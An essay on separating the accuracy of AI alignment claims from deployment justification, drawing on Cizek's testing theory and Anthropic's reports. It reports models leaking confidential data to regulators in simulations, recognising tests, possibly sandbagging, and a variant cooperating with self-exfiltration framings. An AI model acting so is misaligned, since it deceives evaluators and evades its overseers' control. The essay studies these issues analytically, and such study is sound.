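# Separating the accuracy of an alignment claim from the justification for deploying a model

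## Cizek's distinction between what a score means and whether to use it

The American psychometrician Gregory Cizek has argued since 2011 that validating a test score and justifying its use are separate tasks that need separate evidence. Validation means finding out whether the score means what the test's makers take it to mean, while justification means showing that someone should use it for a particular purpose. The prevailing theory in educational and psychological testing puts both under the single word "validity". A company testing an artificial intelligence (AI) model before release faces two similar questions, whether the model behaves as the company describes it and whether the company should release it. Cizek writes about school examinations, admissions tests and professional licences, where the argument over the two questions has run for more than four decades.

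### Validity in educational testing

People use a test score to draw a conclusion about the person who took the test, for example that a student has learned the biology in the curriculum. They often then act on that conclusion, by awarding a diploma or offering a university place. Psychometricians call the attribute that a test aims to measure, such as reading ability or anxiety, a construct. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so the conclusion is always an inference from answers to questions. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), by Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, describes two ways this inference can go wrong. In construct underrepresentation, the test is too narrow and leaves out part of the construct. In construct-irrelevant variance, something other than the construct affects the scores. For example, a biology test written in difficult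 prose gives weak readers low marks however much biology they know, and a reading passage that some pupils have seen before gives those pupils marks that are too high.

The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education jointly publish the field's common rules, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The *Standards* and their predecessors date back to 1954, and Cizek criticises the 2014 edition. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2016), he notes that much about validity is common ground. Validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores rather than to the test itself, so scores on the same biology test may support one conclusion but not another. Validity is also a matter of degree. Investigators should look for evidence both for and against an interpretation,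 and reconsider it when the population of test-takers changes or new evidence appears.

Psychometricians dispute whether validity also covers the action that follows from a score. Messick at first drew a distinction much like Cizek's. In *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment*, Messick (1979) wrote that psychometric evidence can settle, on scientific grounds, whether a test is an adequate measure, while whether a proposed use is appropriate is an ethical question that depends on the likely social consequences. But in the same report he then made both questions part of validity. In *Validity*, Messick (1987) built the combined theory from two bases for justifying a test (evidence and consequences) and two functions of testing (interpretation and use).

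Crossing the two bases (evidence and consequences) with the two functions (interpretation and use) gives a table of four cells. Evidence for an interpretation is what psychometricians ordinarily call construct validity: reasons to trust that the score reflects the attribute. Evidence for a use must also show that the score is relevant to the purpose and that the benefits of testing outweigh its drawbacks. The consequences of an interpretation include the values implied by a label such as "intelligence" or "competence", and the consequences of a use include the social effects of testing. Messick regarded the four cells as facets of one concept because construct validity appears in all of them. Messick also denied that the theory added values to validity from outside, arguing that values had always been part of what scores mean and that the theory only opened them to debate.

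### The two definitions and the two questions

Messick's 1989 chapter, also called *Validity*, contains the definition that later writers cite most. It defines validity as an "integrated evaluative judgment" of how well evidence and theory support the "adequacy and appropriateness of inferences and actions" that people base on scores. The 2014 *Standards* define it more briefly, as the degree to which evidence and theory "support the interpretations of test scores for ...".

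Cizek objects to the same thing in both. An inference is a belief about a test-taker, and an action is something that a school or an employer does. Messick's definition joins the two with an "and", while the *Standards* join them with a "for", and in either case one word has to name the support for a belief and also the support for a policy. An earlier article by Cizek, *Defining and distinguishing validity* (2012), had already called these two "incompatible concerns". The 2016 article turns them into plain questions:

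- What do these scores mean?
- Should these test scores be used for X, where X is a specific use?

Cizek's main example is an end-of-course examination in high school biology. Whether the scores reflect mastery of the biology in the curriculum is a separate question from whether a school system should use them to decide who receives a high school diploma. Cizek makes the same distinction for the American college admissions tests, the ACT and the SAT, separating whether the scores measure preparation for college from whether colleges should use them to admit students.

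### The argument for keeping them apart

Cizek first observes that the two questions are about different things. The meaning of the biology scores is a question about what students know, while the diploma rule is a policy, and anyone evaluating it has to consider people who may never take the examination, such as employers who rely on diplomas. Cizek supports this point with a remark from psychology that judgment and justification are separate processes. The remark is weak support because it concerns how people reach verdicts and later defend them, not which evidence bears on which conclusion. The biology example supports the point better.

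Cizek calls the evidence on the two questions "non-compensatory", meaning that extra evidence on one cannot make up for a lack of it on the other. Suppose subject experts find that the biology paper matches the curriculum very well. Their finding supports reading the scores as a measure of biological knowledge. A school system that wants to tie diplomas to the scores needs that finding, but it doesn't justify the diploma rule, because a match with the curriculum is no reason to withhold a diploma from a student who fails. Now suppose researchers find that the rule keeps more students in school, or drives more of them out. Either result matters a great deal in judging the rule but doesn't help establish whether the paper covers the curriculum.

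If the experts had found a poor match, however, the diploma rule would have lost its justification too, at least in a system that claims to award diplomas for mastery of content. Evidence against a score's intended meaning therefore weakens the case for using it, even though evidence for that meaning is not enough to justify the use.

Messick had called for a single integrated judgment of whether the inference is accurate and the action appropriate. According to Cizek, nobody has ever produced one, and Cizek takes this as perhaps the most compelling sign that the synthesis is impossible in logic as well as in practice. That conclusion goes further than the evidence supports, because the article offers no survey of published validation studies, and the lack of examples could also mean that the work is expensive or that test publishers have little reason to do it. If Cizek is right that no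 examples exist, the profession's official definition of validity has for decades described a judgment that its members do not make.

Cizek concludes from these steps that the meaning of a score must be well supported before anyone uses the score, but that this support alone never justifies a use. Acting on scores whose meaning is unclear would be "professionally reckless", in Cizek's words. Cizek borrows a medical example from William Mehrens (1997). A man has a raised reading on a PSA test, which measures a blood protein that doctors treat as a possible sign of prostate cancer. Whether the reading accurately indicates cancer is a separate question from what results from any treatment he receives. *Evidence based on Consequences of Testing*, a set of teaching slides from the National Assessment Governing Board, which oversees the main national assessment of American schoolchildren, contains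 a harsher hypothetical case. Many people take their own lives after testing positive on a highly accurate new cancer test. This terrible consequence would be a strong reason to change how doctors give the test or report its results, but the test would still detect cancer just as well.

### The order of work

Cizek's diagram runs from validation on the left to justification on the right. Investigators first write down the claim that the scores are meant to support, such as "these scores reflect mastery of the biology standards", and then gather evidence for and against it. A two-way arrow joins the claim and the evidence because the evidence may lead investigators to restate the claim, which may then require different evidence. They then judge whether the evidence as a whole is positive or negative.

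The main effort shifts to the right half only after a positive result. There, the people proposing a use state it, collect evidence on whether it is a good idea, and reach a second verdict, again positive or negative. If they go ahead, running the test produces more information, mostly about whether the use is still justified but occasionally about what the scores mean. This order is usual but not strict, since validation continues for as long as the test does and work on justification can start as soon as somebody contemplates a use. Cizek adds that each intended interpretation needs its own validation, in the left half, and each intended use needs its own justification, in the right. A biology examination used both to award diplomas and to rank teachers would need two justifications, even if a single validation served both uses.

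### Evidence for each question

For each task, Cizek lists four sources of evidence, from which investigators choose those that suit the particular claim or use.

| Question | Source of evidence | What investigators might examine |
|---|---|---|
| What do the scores mean? | Test content | The match between the questions and the curriculum, or between the questions and the tasks of a job |
| | Response processes | How test-takers arrive at their answers, for example by thinking aloud as they work |
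| | Relationships among variables | Whether answers to different items agree with one another; whether scores agree with other measures of the same attribute |
| | Development and administration | How item writers work, reviews for bias, scoring procedures, security against cheating |
| Should people use them for X? | Consequences | Expected benefits, possible harms, rates of false positives and false negatives |
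| | Costs | The total cost, costs against benefits, what else the money and time could have bought |
| | Alternatives | Other kinds of test, and ways of reaching the same goal without a test |
| | Fairness | Whether those affected had a say, whether students had the chance to learn the material and fair notice of the test, and how the effects differ between groups |

Most of the upper half is standard psychometrics, with two changes. Cizek merges two sources of evidence that the *Standards* list separately, the internal structure of a test and its relations to other variables, because both involve checking whether things vary together as theory predicts. Cizek also adds evidence about how the test was developed and administered. If pupils have seen the test in advance, high scores no longer indicate knowledge, so test security is part of the case for what the scores mean.

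The most important change is that Cizek removes consequences from the upper half. The 2014 *Standards* list the consequences of testing as the fifth of five sources of validity evidence, and Cizek calls this source the outlier. The other four help an investigator decide whether the biology scores reflect knowledge of biology, and in Cizek's view the effects of the diploma rule ordinarily do not. Consequences remain important in the lower half, where they are one of four equally valuable kinds of evidence, along with costs, alternatives and fairness. A school system has to weigh them before it adopts the rule.

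Cizek lists the rates of false positives and false negatives under consequences, although an error rate is a fact about accuracy. Cizek does not explain why, but a likely reason is that such errors exist only once somebody has set a pass mark for some purpose, and their importance depends on that purpose. For example, wrongly refusing a diploma harms a student, while wrongly passing a trainee surgeon harms patients.

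Methods for justifying the use of a score are much less developed than methods for studying its meaning, which psychometricians have refined over many decades. Cizek thinks the psychometric methods are poorly suited to questions of use. A correlation coefficient, for example, cannot show whether a graduation rule does more good than harm. Cizek therefore looks to programme evaluation, which studies whether efforts such as public health campaigns or teaching schemes are worth running. Programme evaluators already assess needs and compare costs with benefits. They also expect the people affected by a programme to disagree about what counts as a good result and to differ in how well they can argue their case. To justify a use this way, evaluators would first state it clearly, then identify who has a stake in it, decide which questions to answer, collect credible data on those questions and document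 the whole process.

Cizek offers this as a first attempt and says that other approaches deserve study. The motive is partly political. Cizek argues that the loudest and best-funded parties too often decide what a test is for, and that the decision should rest more on evidence for the intended use than on the rhetoric of anyone with a financial or political interest in it.

### When consequences bear on meaning

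Cizek allows one exception to the rule that consequences do not change what scores mean. It comes from an experiment that the psychologist Robert Guion described in 1980. Men and women packed golf balls into cartons from an assembly line, and the experimenters judged them on speed. When the line was fixed very close to the packers, women did better because their arms were shorter on average, while the men were too cramped to move quickly, so more men than women "failed".

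The difference in failure rates was a consequence of the test, and it exposed a fault in the measurement. The experimenters meant to measure packing speed, but the arrangement of the room made the scores depend partly on arm length. This is construct-irrelevant variance, and perhaps nobody would have looked for it if the results had been less uneven. An employer could still have said correctly that women packed faster on average under those conditions, but would have been wrong to conclude that women are faster packers in general. How much the later evidence damages a claim depends on how broad the claim was.

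Cizek and Messick disagree less here than their definitions suggest. Messick also held that harmful consequences do not by themselves make a test use invalid. They count against validity when they stem from a flaw in the measurement, such as a test that omits part of the attribute or picks up something irrelevant. Harm that follows from an accurate description is a problem of social policy. They disagree about whether one concept, and one final judgment, should also cover that policy problem. Shepard (2016), replying to Cizek in the same journal issue, defends a definition that includes test use, and Michael Kane had warned in 2009 that removing such matters from "validity" would mean rewriting much of the profession's standard advice. Cizek answers that the advice should be rewritten. He keeps the same position in a later book, which introduces the evidence for a score's intended meaning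 and the evidence for a test's use as two fundamental aspects of defensible testing, according to UNC School of Education's *Gregory Cizek's new book — 'Validity' — published* (2020).

Values enter into both of Cizek's tasks, working out what a score means and deciding whether to use it. In Cizek's diagram, a single label, "Value Implications", stretches across the top of both halves. Investigators who study what a score means must decide which evidence to seek, how much weight to give each piece and how favourable a mixed result is, and equally qualified people can disagree about the same evidence because they value different things. The two tasks involve different questions and therefore need different evidence, but they don't divide into facts for scientists and values for policymakers. Messick's 1979 formula, with its scientific grounds and ethical grounds, comes closer to that division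 than anything in Cizek.

An alignment assessment is the AI counterpart of a testing programme. It consists of the tests, audits and monitoring that a developer or outside evaluator uses to reach a conclusion about how a model behaves, or is disposed to behave, under stated conditions. That conclusion is an alignment claim, and it can be true or false. A deployment decision settles whether to make a particular model available to particular users, including the developer's own staff, with particular tools, permissions and safeguards. Suppose a company builds a coding agent, a model that writes, edits and runs software with little supervision. An assessment might support the claim that the agent almost always reports it when its code fails on tasks like those in the tests. The company would still have to decide whether to let the agent change a hospital's live billing system, or to confine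 it to a copy and have an engineer check its changes before they go live.

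## From test scores to AI models: three questions that need separate answers

Cizek's question about use concerns scores, as in the diploma rule, but the company with the coding agent has to decide whether to use the agent itself. In education somebody else usually makes the comparable decision. An employer may hire the student later, after looking at references and an interview as well as the diploma, and that employer did not write the diploma rule. An AI company often writes the rule and also decides where each model goes, so the two can look like one decision. They need different evidence, which leaves three questions about an alignment assessment:

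- What does this assessment result show about the model?
- Should this result serve as a release gate, meaning a rule that makes deployment depend on an assessment result?
- Should anyone deploy this model here, with these users, tools, permissions and safeguards?

The release gate corresponds to the diploma rule. It is a standing policy for many models, including some not yet built, and Cizek's evidence about consequences, costs, alternatives and fairness applies directly to it. The deployment decision concerns one model in one place. Its justification can draw on the assessment, but also on what the model can do, what it is allowed to do, who checks its work and how useful it would be.

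### An inconclusive test of Claude Opus 4.6

In late January 2026, the AI developer Anthropic gave early versions of its model Claude Opus 4.6 to Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for misalignment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on tests of the model, includes a summary that Apollo co-wrote. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo thought it could learn little more without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time, and it gave no formal assessment. The two organisations agreed that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

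The result therefore shows almost nothing about how Opus 4.6 behaves. Anthropic did not make the release depend on it, since the company did not wait for a conclusive one from Apollo. It deployed the model relying on its own audits, tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, pilot use inside and outside the company, and a strict tier of safeguards against misuse.

Critics object to the missing gate. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the objection most sharply, arguing that Anthropic treated as a footnote what should have been an alarm. Someone can accept this and still approve of the release. In his post *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, thought the release was correct but the process behind it was "breaking down" and unlikely to give the right answer reliably for the next major model.

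A gate that required a conclusive outside test would have delayed Opus 4.6 and given Anthropic a reason to allow testers more time. It could also have backfired, because a developer might pass it by training a model not to remark on tests, which would stop the remarks without making the test more informative. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February to estimate the risk from its models and safeguards together, acknowledges the related problem that evaluations predict behaviour in new circumstances less well when they closely resemble the training environments. Anthropic responds that it generates many new test scenarios and kept the data from this assessment out of training. Still, a gate increases the temptation to train towards the test, so adopting one can change what later results show. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a framework for testing language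 models, treats a rule for aggregating results as a new use of them, which needs its own evidence.

One model can also be deployed in several ways, and the answer can differ for each. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's staff heavily use an internal model that the company has no plans to release. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions that it never intended to release, so the decision not to release it is not evidence that it behaves badly. Anthropic also released one underlying model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5, the form for general use, has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

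### Accurate results and favourable results

In Cizek's diagram, a positive verdict on the validation evidence means that the evidence supports the claim, whether or not the student did well. A failing mark in biology can be as accurate as a pass, and "the model misbehaves in 5% of these tasks" can be as accurate as "the model behaved well throughout". Saying that a model "passed" an alignment assessment hides the difference between an accurate claim and a good result.

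An accurate but unfavourable claim about a model can even support deploying it. Suppose researchers want to test whether a monitoring system catches misbehaviour, and so need a model that misbehaves at a known rate. If the rate is 5%, they can run the model through 1,000 tasks on an isolated machine, expect about 50 incidents, and count how many the monitor catches.

Anthropic does something similar with versions of its models that it trains to refuse fewer requests. It uses them to measure dangerous capabilities in areas such as biology, where the ordinary model would decline to take part and the test would underestimate what a thief or a determined misuser could extract. When Anthropic audited one such variant of Claude Opus, it found almost no refusals, even when the model was instructed to refuse. The variant was also much more permissive in judging other models' cooperation with harmful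 requests, and it cooperated significantly more with prompts that described it as having already copied itself out of the company's control. These are poor results for a public assistant, and Anthropic generally keeps such variants out of its coding tool and ordinary advice work, where they would have more opportunity for sabotage. The audit covered only behaviour, so it is weaker evidence about hidden intentions than about refusals.

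Even an accurate percentage may omit the information most important to a deployment decision. The main automated audit of Opus 4.6 averaged scores over about 2,400 simulated investigations, and Anthropic warns that such averages do not separate rare, severe behaviour from frequent, mild behaviour. A model that gives detailed help with chemical weapons in a quarter of cases might score about the same as one that always helps to sabotage a friend's birthday party. Both averages could be correct, but a sensible company would not make the same deployment decision for the two models.

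### Four combinations of claim and deployment

Sometimes there is enough evidence for an alignment claim but not enough reason to deploy the model, sometimes the reverse, and sometimes both or neither.

**Established claim, warranted deployment.** Suppose evaluators have good evidence that the coding agent reports 98% of its failures on tasks like those the hospital will set. The company gives the agent a copy of the billing system, and an engineer checks each change before it goes live. The engineer uses the agent's reports to decide where to look, while the copy and the checks limit the damage from unreported failures.

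**Established claim, unwarranted deployment.** Now the company gives the same agent direct control of the live system. The claim is still true, but an honest report of a failure may arrive after patients have received the wrong bills. An unfavourable claim can rule out a deployment more directly. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 leaked confidential material to regulators or the press at a low but persistent rate in simulated organisations that were concealing serious harm. Anthropic still released the model, but recommended against deployments that combine powerful tools with information that a reasonable person could take as evidence of serious institutional wrongdoing.

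Deploying a model can be justified even when claims about its alignment haven't been established. A company might use a small model to sort incoming messages and flag possible misuse without studying whether the model has dangerous goals. Limited use of a more capable model may also be justified before its assessment is complete. Anthropic accepts small-scale use at that stage, provided there is meaningful oversight or monitoring whenever the model can affect the outside world.

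**Unestablished claim, unwarranted deployment.** Suppose the company trains the coding agent further (fine-tunes it) on the hospital's records, then connects the new version to the live system, relying on the old version's test results. The new version might still work well, but the company would have no good reason to expect it. Anthropic lists a similar event among the events that would undermine its February argument: deploying a newly fine-tuned model broadly, even internally, without a fresh audit. Small amounts of fine-tuning can change alignment significantly, so Anthropic exempts only very small "patch" runs. These must use less than 5% of the computing power of the original fine-tuning, and there must be good reason to expect no substantial change in the relevant behaviour.

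### When a deployment needs an alignment claim

Cizek calls strong evidence for a score's meaning a "necessary but insufficient condition" for using the test. The live billing system shows why such evidence is insufficient. The evidence is necessary almost by definition, because anyone who acts on a score relies on what it means, and the same is true of anyone who uses an alignment assessment as a release gate. But a deployment can go ahead for reasons unrelated to an alignment assessment, and then evidence for the assessment's accuracy isn't necessary.

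An appendix to the February risk report shows how common this is. In it, Anthropic inventories the models that it serves to customers and to its own staff, grouped by use, capability and potential for dangerous unintended goals. Many of them, it argues, pose low risk "roughly regardless of alignment properties" because they can do little or because people use them little. Four of the eight entries show the range:

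| Category | Use and capability | Alignment notes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Many users and uses; Anthropic's best model at the time | Broadly, though not universally, reassuring |
| Claude Gov, for national security work | Users with security clearance; Anthropic does not currently monitor usage | One version roughly in line with its ordinary counterpart; others unknown |
| Other fine-tuned models, from Anthropic or its customers | Limited use; capability presumably similar to the underlying models | Not evaluated |
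| Small models for narrow purposes, such as detecting misuse | Substantially less capable than the main commercial models | Not evaluated |

Anthropic makes the point more strongly elsewhere, saying that some of its models are so much weaker than Opus 4.6 that they would cause little concern even if they had dangerous goals.

The arithmetic behind this reasoning appears in the company's next risk report, from August 2026. As thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, recounts, Anthropic there factors each kind of misalignment risk into three terms:

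*expected unmitigated harm = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of that harm left unmitigated*

An alignment claim mainly concerns the probability. Limits on capability and permissions reduce the harm, and safeguards reduce the fraction left unmitigated. If a model can do almost no harm, the product of the three stays close to zero even when the probability is 1. A risk rating therefore does not measure alignment alone. That includes the rating of "very low, but higher than for previous models" that Anthropic gave a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

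*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) suggests that when the evidence leaves several credible possibilities, an assessor should ask whether the same action would be justified under each. For a small message filter, the company would make the same decision whether or not the model is well behaved. For an agent that controls live hospital bills, the decision depends on whether the model is well behaved, so the company needs evidence about that.

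A justification that sets the alignment claim aside still needs evidence, because it now relies on a claim about capability or use that may also be poorly supported. In the inventory, the capability of the fine-tuned models is only "presumably" similar to that of the models underneath. Claude Gov fits the low-risk criteria less well than most, and Anthropic gave it a separate, lightweight alignment assessment. The report is about the risk of catastrophe, and a model can pose little risk of catastrophe but a high risk of ordinary harm. For example, a filter with no dangerous goals may still miss half the messages it should catch. Its owner can do without evidence about its goals but still needs evidence about its error rate, which is also a claim about how the model behaves.

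Capability and alignment are not fully independent either. A model might sandbag, deliberately doing worse on a test than it could, and so appear too weak to be dangerous. Anthropic therefore treats an unexplained decline in measured capability during training as a possible reason to revise its risk argument. Sandbagging matters little for a small filter and more for a model near the frontier. The terms in the three-term formula are also not fully independent, because a model that could secretly evade oversight would be harder both to assess and to stop. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the most important claim in the August report is that models probably lack strong abilities of this kind.

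Cizek's condition therefore needs a qualification, because a deployment requires an established alignment claim only where its justification relies on that claim. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 in research, training and security, sometimes without a human operator, and its justification for doing so did rely on an alignment claim. The company's case for very low risk combined safeguards and limits on capability with evidence that the model had no dangerous, consistently pursued goals. If that evidence had failed, Anthropic would have needed a new argument or a more restricted deployment.

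### How a model differs from a pupil

A model's behaviour depends on its scaffold, the prompts, tools, memory and interface that developers build around it, much more than a pupil's knowledge of biology depends on the classroom. The scaffold resembles the position of the assembly line in Guion's golf-ball experiment, where a change in the room changed who packed fastest. It can matter even when the model stays the same. Anthropic found misuse in a graphical computer environment that was rare or absent in text conversations, and *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) describes a scaffold that improved one model's score and had no detectable effect on another's.

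In Cizek's framework, deciding to use a test does not ordinarily change what its scores mean. But a decision to deploy a model often includes choosing a scaffold, which sets the conditions under which the alignment claim has to hold. If evaluators tested the coding agent in a text window and the hospital gives it a mouse, a browser and a memory of past sessions, the old result may still be accurate for the text window, but the hospital needs evidence about the agent it is going to run.

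Pupils also know when they are being tested, but this does little harm to a biology test, because the examiners want to see their best work and awareness of the test cannot supply knowledge they lack. An alignment assessment aims to find out what a model will ordinarily do, much as a health inspector wants to know how a restaurant kitchen is ordinarily kept. A kitchen that is clean only on inspection days would pass every inspection. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, creates the same difficulty. When the UK AI Security Institute asked Opus 4.6 which of two conversations was a test, the model chose correctly 80% of the time.

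Such a model could repeatedly pass the tests required for release without giving much evidence of how it would behave afterwards. The institute found no sabotage of safety research by Opus 4.6 in its own tests, but its researchers cautioned that a model might wait for a setting where it was highly confident it wouldn't be caught.

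## Choosing between one judgment and two: the objections to Cizek

Cizek's 2016 article appeared in a special issue of the journal *Assessment in Education*, alongside work by colleagues who disagreed with it. Much of the disagreement is about how to use the word "validity", which matters little to a company deciding whether to release a coding agent. But some of the objections would apply whatever word was used. If they are right, a company can't find out how a model behaves without first deciding where to deploy it, and the people who test the model can't leave the value judgments to somebody else.

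### Whether anyone can study meaning apart from use

Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, argues that investigators cannot gather evidence of what scores mean until they know what the scores are for. Psychometricians already accept that a test's purpose governs its design. A reading test that schools use to place pupils in classes must be most precise near the pass mark, while one that compares school systems must be fair to the curriculum of each. A mathematics problem about the weight of snow on a roof may suit a classroom in Colorado but would be biased in a test that compares pupils there with pupils in Florida. Shepard asks why purpose should guide a test's design but not its evaluation.

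Her main example is the study of how well a test matches a curriculum, which Cizek lists as evidence of meaning. (Education researchers call this an alignment study, a term unrelated to AI alignment.) Suppose a state has just replaced its curriculum standards. To find out whether the test can track progress towards the new standards, an investigator must compare it with those standards. But if the state wants to use the test to award diplomas to students who learned under the old standards, the investigator must compare it with the old ones. The test might match one set well and the other badly, so the investigator needs to know the intended use before starting the study.

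Shepard's legal example is Griggs v. Duke Power, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. The company used intelligence tests to choose employees for its higher-level jobs. The tests had a discriminatory effect on Black workers, and the company had no evidence that the scores were related to performance in those jobs. The court ruled against the company and wrote that a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". In Shepard's reading, evidence that the tests measured intelligence would not have helped the company, because it needed a measure of intelligence relevant to the work.

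A good reply for Cizek is that a new use often calls for a new claim about meaning. "These scores reflect mastery of the old standards" and "these scores reflect mastery of the new standards" are two claims, and each needs its own validation. The intended use helps investigators decide which claim is worth testing, but whether the test matches the old standards still doesn't depend on whether a school should withhold diplomas. Griggs also raises two separate questions. The first is whether the scores predicted job performance. This is a factual question, and Cizek already counts correlations with outcomes of that kind as evidence of meaning. The second is whether an employer should use a predictive test that excludes more Black applicants than white ones, which correlations can't settle.

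The reply preserves the distinction but weakens the case for Cizek's order of work, in which investigators address meaning before use. In Shepard's examples, they have to consider the use before they can state the claim. Cizek's order isn't strict, but the diagram still needs an arrow from the intended use back to the first claim.

For the coding agent too, the intended deployment helps set the conditions in the alignment claim and how much testing is enough. Suppose evaluators find that the agent reports 98% of its failures on short programming exercises. In the court's terms, they have measured the agent in the abstract. The hospital needs a claim about the agent working with old billing software, incomplete documentation and errors that may show up days later. A developer who sells one model to thousands of customers can't tailor its claim and testing to every use, so each customer has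 to start from the general claim and check whether the tested conditions resemble its own.

A claim can specify the conditions of a deployment without judging whether the deployment is justified. One of Cizek's two factual questions is whether ACT and SAT scores measure "high school preparation for success in college", and Shepard points out that this phrase already contains the intended use. If students with high scores still needed a remedial writing course, the result would count against both the interpretation of the scores and the admissions policy. The alignment claim "This agent is safe for unsupervised hospital work" has the same defect, because nobody could test it without deciding how much harm is acceptable and what the safeguards will catch. An evaluator could test the claim "the agent reports at least 98% of its failures on billing tasks like these" without deciding either.

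### How people hear "valid" and "aligned"

Shepard's other main objection is that Cizek's use of "valid" would mislead the public. Psychometricians gave a common English word a technical sense, then taught courts, parents and officials to rely on it. Shepard thinks most people now take "valid" to mean roughly that a test is adequate for its purpose. It would be a "bait-and-switch tactic", Shepard argues, to tell them that a test is valid while meaning only that it measures something accurately.

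Shepard's example is Larry P. v. Riles. In 1972 a court in California stopped schools from using IQ tests to place Black children in separate classes for pupils the schools labelled "educable mentally retarded". Shepard allows that the test might have been a valid measure of intelligence in another context. It was not valid for deciding whether these children had enough intelligence to benefit from an ordinary classroom. A judge who heard an expert call the test "valid" in the narrow sense could easily have taken it as support for the placements.

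The evidence about public usage is thin. Shepard reports 56,300 search results for the phrase "reliable, valid, and fair", but this number doesn't show what people understand by the phrase, and she presents her own reading as a fair bet. The broad definition is also hard for the public to follow. In *Living In a Post-Validity World*, DePascale (2016) says its main imperfection is that it is extremely difficult to describe to lay audiences, citing Stephen Sireci, a psychometrician who defends the definition.

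Newton and Shaw (2015), in *Disagreement over the best way to use the word ‘validity’*, point out that either definition of "valid" can mislead people. If the word covers only measurement, people may take good measurement as a reason to use the test. They may take a bad use of the test as a sign that the scores are wrong if "valid" also covers consequences. Newton and Shaw conclude that logic alone can't settle which definition to adopt, because the choice depends on which misunderstanding does more damage.

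"Aligned" can be misunderstood in both ways. In *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018), Paul Christiano uses it for an AI that is trying to do what its operator wants. A hospital manager who reads that a coding agent is "aligned" may well take it as a recommendation, but an agent that is trying to help can still misread a billing rule and send out ten thousand wrong invoices. The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model must be misaligned because its developer hasn't released it.

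Newton and Shaw consider three options for the word "validity": agreeing on a precise definition, accepting a loose everyday sense like that of "healthy", or retiring the word. They doubt that the first will ever succeed, after nearly a century of attempts. Retiring the word is less drastic than it sounds. They know of a 510-page textbook on language assessment whose index has no entry for validity. Evaluators of AI models could easily do without the word "aligned". "The agent reported 98% of its failures on these 1,000 tasks" gives the hospital more information than "the agent is aligned", and is harder to mistake for advice to buy it. Shepard's objection is thus a good reason to avoid calling a model "aligned" without further detail, but it doesn't show that asking whether an alignment claim is accurate is the same as asking whether deployment is justified.

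### Sireci and the tests that nobody uses

In his contribution to the special issue, *On the Validity of Useless Tests* (2016), Sireci objects that people act on the scores they interpret, so a definition of validity that leaves out use would suit only tests that nobody uses. Sireci and Benítez add an ethical reason in *Evidence for Test Validation* (2023), a guide for practitioners. They argue that validity evidence must justify the actions based on scores because those actions are what affect people. Shepard likewise argues that anyone who limits validity to interpretation must either suppose that the results will go unused or admit that further questions of legitimacy exist and give them another name.

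Cizek puts questions about use under a separate name, "justification", and requires evidence for it. Sireci treats a sound interpretation as necessary but not sufficient for a sound use, and Cizek says this in almost the same words. They agree on how interpretation and use are related but disagree about whether "validity" refers to one step or to the whole process.

A practical worry remains that nobody will do the work that "validation" doesn't cover. Newton and Shaw reproduce an exchange about this between Messick and Lee Cronbach, one of the founders of modern validity theory. Cronbach wrote in 1988 that people might prefer to leave consequences out of the meaning of "validation", but could not deny the obligation to review them. Messick replied that this was too weak, because he saw validity as the only genuine imperative in testing, so an obligation outside it would have no basis.

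In Cizek's favour, the profession's official definition of validity has included use for decades, yet Cizek still finds validation "too often anaemic" and justification too often left to the powerful. If that is right, putting both tasks under one word has not got them done. But Shepard disputes Cizek's claim that nobody has produced Messick's integrated judgment, arguing that Cizek looks for it in a single publication when it takes a programme of research.

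Her leading example is a 1982 National Research Council panel, co-led by Messick, on placing children in special education. The panel first asked what placement was supposed to achieve, which was better teaching than the child would get in the regular classroom. It then reviewed research on the harm done by labels and on the poor teaching in segregated classes. It concluded that no measure, however good, could be valid for placing children if the placements didn't work.

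The panel's work weakens Cizek's claim that nobody can bring the two kinds of evidence together. But it still contains two distinct findings, one about what IQ tests measure (current functioning, not an inborn trait) and one about whether special classes helped. Shepard also accepts that complete syntheses of this kind are rare.

A single judgment would be even harder to make for AI models. A school system that commissions an examination usually has one or two uses in mind, but one assessment of a model may inform hundreds of decisions by different organisations, some of them months later. The hospital may not yet have thought of buying the coding agent when the evaluators finish their work. They cannot judge the hospital's decision, but they can describe the conditions they tested well enough for the hospital to use the results. Sireci's warning applies here because if the hospital relies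 only on the assessment, nobody will have asked whether live access is a good idea.

### Values in the choice of what to measure

A different objection holds that values shape a measurement before anyone takes it. According to Shepard, values affect how investigators name and define a construct, whom they ask to review the questions, which populations they use to set the scale, and which group differences they remove or leave in. A "reading" test containing only phonics and vocabulary would be a poor way to judge phonics-only teaching, because it would omit comprehension. Shepard credits the philosopher Ken Howe with the point that words like "reading" carry approval, and that people would have no interest in them if they had no connection with action.

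"Aligned" implies more approval than "reading" does. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally engaged in whistleblowing in simulated organisations. One assessor may call this misaligned because nobody authorised it, while another may think a well-behaved agent should do it. They could agree about what happened in every transcript and still disagree about the label, because applying it requires a view of what the model ought to do and whose wishes it ought to follow.

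This objection is most damaging to people who want a stricter division than Cizek does. Borsboom and Wijsen (2016), in *Frankenstein's validity monster*, argue that science and politics should stay separate. They distinguish whether a test measures what its makers intend (a question of truth), whether anyone has enough evidence to say so (a question of evidence), and whether people should use it (a question of ethics). Like Cizek, they hold that no single judgment can combine these questions. They write that IQ tests do not become better measures because their use has advanced society.

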